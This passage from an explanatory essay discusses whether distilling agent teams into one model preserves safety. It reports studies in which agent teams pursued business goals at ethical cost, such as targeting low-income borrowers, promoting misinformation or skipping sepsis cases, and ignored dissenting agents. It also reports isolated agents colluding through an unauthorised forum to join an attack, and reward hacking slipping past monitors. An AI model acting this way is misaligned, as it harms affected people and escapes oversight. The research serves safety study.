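The main experiments also didn't test whether the student refused harmful requests or resisted hidden instructions. A search found no experiments that measured a team's safety before and after distilling it into one model. In their survey of agent distillation, Luo and colleagues recommend comparing the teacher, the original student and the distilled student on the same tasks, and recording which tools each can use. Developers could use the same comparison to test safety.

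### When one agent is safer than a team

The argument so far assumes that the team is safer than a single model, which can be false. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, compared teams of agents with single agents running on the same model. They wrote 12 tasks in which a harmful choice could serve a business goal.

In ten of the tasks, a consultancy had to write a business proposal. The researchers based these tasks on cases in which US federal agencies had penalised companies for practices such as discriminatory lending. A judge model scored each proposal's business value and its adherence to Claude's constitution, Anthropic's description of how Claude should behave. In the other two tasks, software teams built a news recommender that could gain views by promoting misinformation, and a hospital system that could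 save money by leaving possible sepsis cases untreated. Software measured the results of these two tasks.

The table shows the team's average score minus the single agent's, on a scale from 0 to 1. The ethics score measures how well agents follow the constitution in the consultancy tasks, avoid misinformation in the news task, and detect sepsis in the hospital task.

| Task | Business, Opus 4.1 | Ethics, Opus 4.1 | Business, Opus 4.5 | Ethics, Opus 4.5 |
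|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | +0.550 | −0.483 | +0.062 | −0.045 |
| News recommender | +0.087 | −0.142 | +0.098 | −0.142 |
| Sepsis treatment | +0.163 | −0.154 | +0.013 | −0.007 |

With Claude Opus 4.1, teams did better on business goals and worse on ethics than single agents in all three settings. One client was a bank that wanted more profit from lending. According to a summary by Infobae, the single agent refused to target the most profitable customers on the grounds that this was predatory, and suggested financial health programmes instead. It scored 0.1 for business and 1.0 for ethics. The team planned a campaign aimed at customers in low-income areas and scored 0.8 for business and 0.35 for ethics.

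Single agents refused more often, but this explained only about 22% of the ethics gap in the consultancy tasks. Human raters who didn't know which system had written each proposal also scored the teams lower, with an average of 0.38 compared with 0.72 for single agents.

Shen and colleagues found two main causes in the transcripts. Managers divided the work into narrow jobs, and an agent asked only for a financial projection didn't consider who might be harmed. Agents that did raise concerns often had no effect, because other agents ignored their emails and then stopped writing to them. Reviewers in the software teams tended to run the existing tests and approve the work. One reviewer had built a balanced recommender itself, but still approved another agent's plan that maximised misinformation.

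The single agent avoided these failures because it had the whole problem in one context. Its instructions also listed the team's roles and asked it to simulate a discussion among them, so in the consultancy tasks it was close to a single-agent version of the team. This is good evidence that merging a team into one agent by prompting can make it safer.

It is weaker evidence for distillation, because a student trained on the Opus 4.1 teams' proposals would learn from the less ethical ones, whereas the single agent in these experiments was the original model. A developer who wants the single agent's judgment would have to choose the training examples carefully or avoid training on the teams' work.

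The results also leave open whether an outside monitor would help. The software reviewers were themselves coders, running on the same model and pursuing the same goal as the agents they reviewed. Shen and colleagues report that simple reviews did not close the gap, but they leave dedicated monitors to future research. All their findings are compatible with merging the workers and keeping a monitor outside.

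The size of the ethics gap between teams and single agents depends on the model. With Opus 4.5, the gap almost disappeared in the consultancy and hospital tasks but stayed the same in the news task. GPT-4.1 mostly showed no gap, but its single agents also scored poorly on ethics. Better training of individual agents can therefore make a team safer, but not on every task.

Separate agents can also spread misconduct among themselves. According to Infobae, the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research investigated an attack on the AI platform Hugging Face. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated through an unauthorised forum. Once agents on the forum found a way to attack, more than 90% of the 533 active agents joined in. Merging the agents would have removed that channel, but so would enforcing their isolation.

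### Training safe behaviour into the weights

A developer can train a model to behave well instead of relying on a monitor. OpenAI's deliberative alignment, for example, trains a model to recall written safety rules and reason about them before it answers. The rules no longer have to be in the prompt, so this is partly a form of context distillation.

*Correct Precedents Induce Policy Violations in On-Device LLM Agents* (2026) tests a similar idea on small agents that run on a user's own device. Seeing a correct earlier decision could lead these agents to break a rule in a later case. After distillation, they followed the rules in nearly all new cases of the kinds they had trained on. The other remedies compared needed extra text, tools or model calls on every use, but distillation needed nothing extra after training. That matters when the device can't run a second model or the user could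 switch off a monitor.

Results were less consistent on families of cases left out of training. Four of the six individually trained models tested on them passed. That fits the argument about approved examples, since what a student learns on familiar cases may not extend to unfamiliar ones.

The method of distillation also affects how much safety carries over. *Can Native Safety Travel?* (2026) describes distilling a model whose pretraining had emphasised safety into an ordinary model of about the same size. The student came closest to the teacher's resistance to attacks, and kept most of its usefulness, when it was trained on text it had generated, with the teacher guiding its word choices. Training on the teacher's text could leave the student less robust than a model with ordinary safety training.

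Askin and colleagues found that the same kind of training also spreads misalignment effectively, so the outcome depends heavily on the teacher. In support of the optimistic case, they also found that an aligned teacher restored a misaligned student's good behaviour, and that fine-tuning on aligned examples of almost any single kind of task reduced misalignment to near zero across a broad set of prompts.

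### Keeping a monitor after distillation

A developer can train safe behaviour into the student and still have another model check its work. But the monitor that approved the training examples may add little protection on requests like those in training. If 0.1% of the programs it approved are unsafe, a student that copies the approved programs perfectly will write unsafe ones at the same rate. The monitor will catch few of these because they resemble the unsafe programs it missed before.

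A monitor that played no part in the training has a better chance of detecting reward hacking, especially if it learned from different data or has evidence of its own, such as hidden tests. Eisenstein and colleagues evaluated their policies with two larger models, and the one that had not trained on the reward models' preference data detected more reward hacking.

The original monitor is still useful on unfamiliar requests. If the student has the coder's weakness and writes unsafe programs for half of them, a monitor that misses 10% of unsafe programs would reduce the rate to 5%, as it did for the team. Distillation can still reduce compute with the monitor in place, since a student and a monitor can make two model calls where a debating team makes many.
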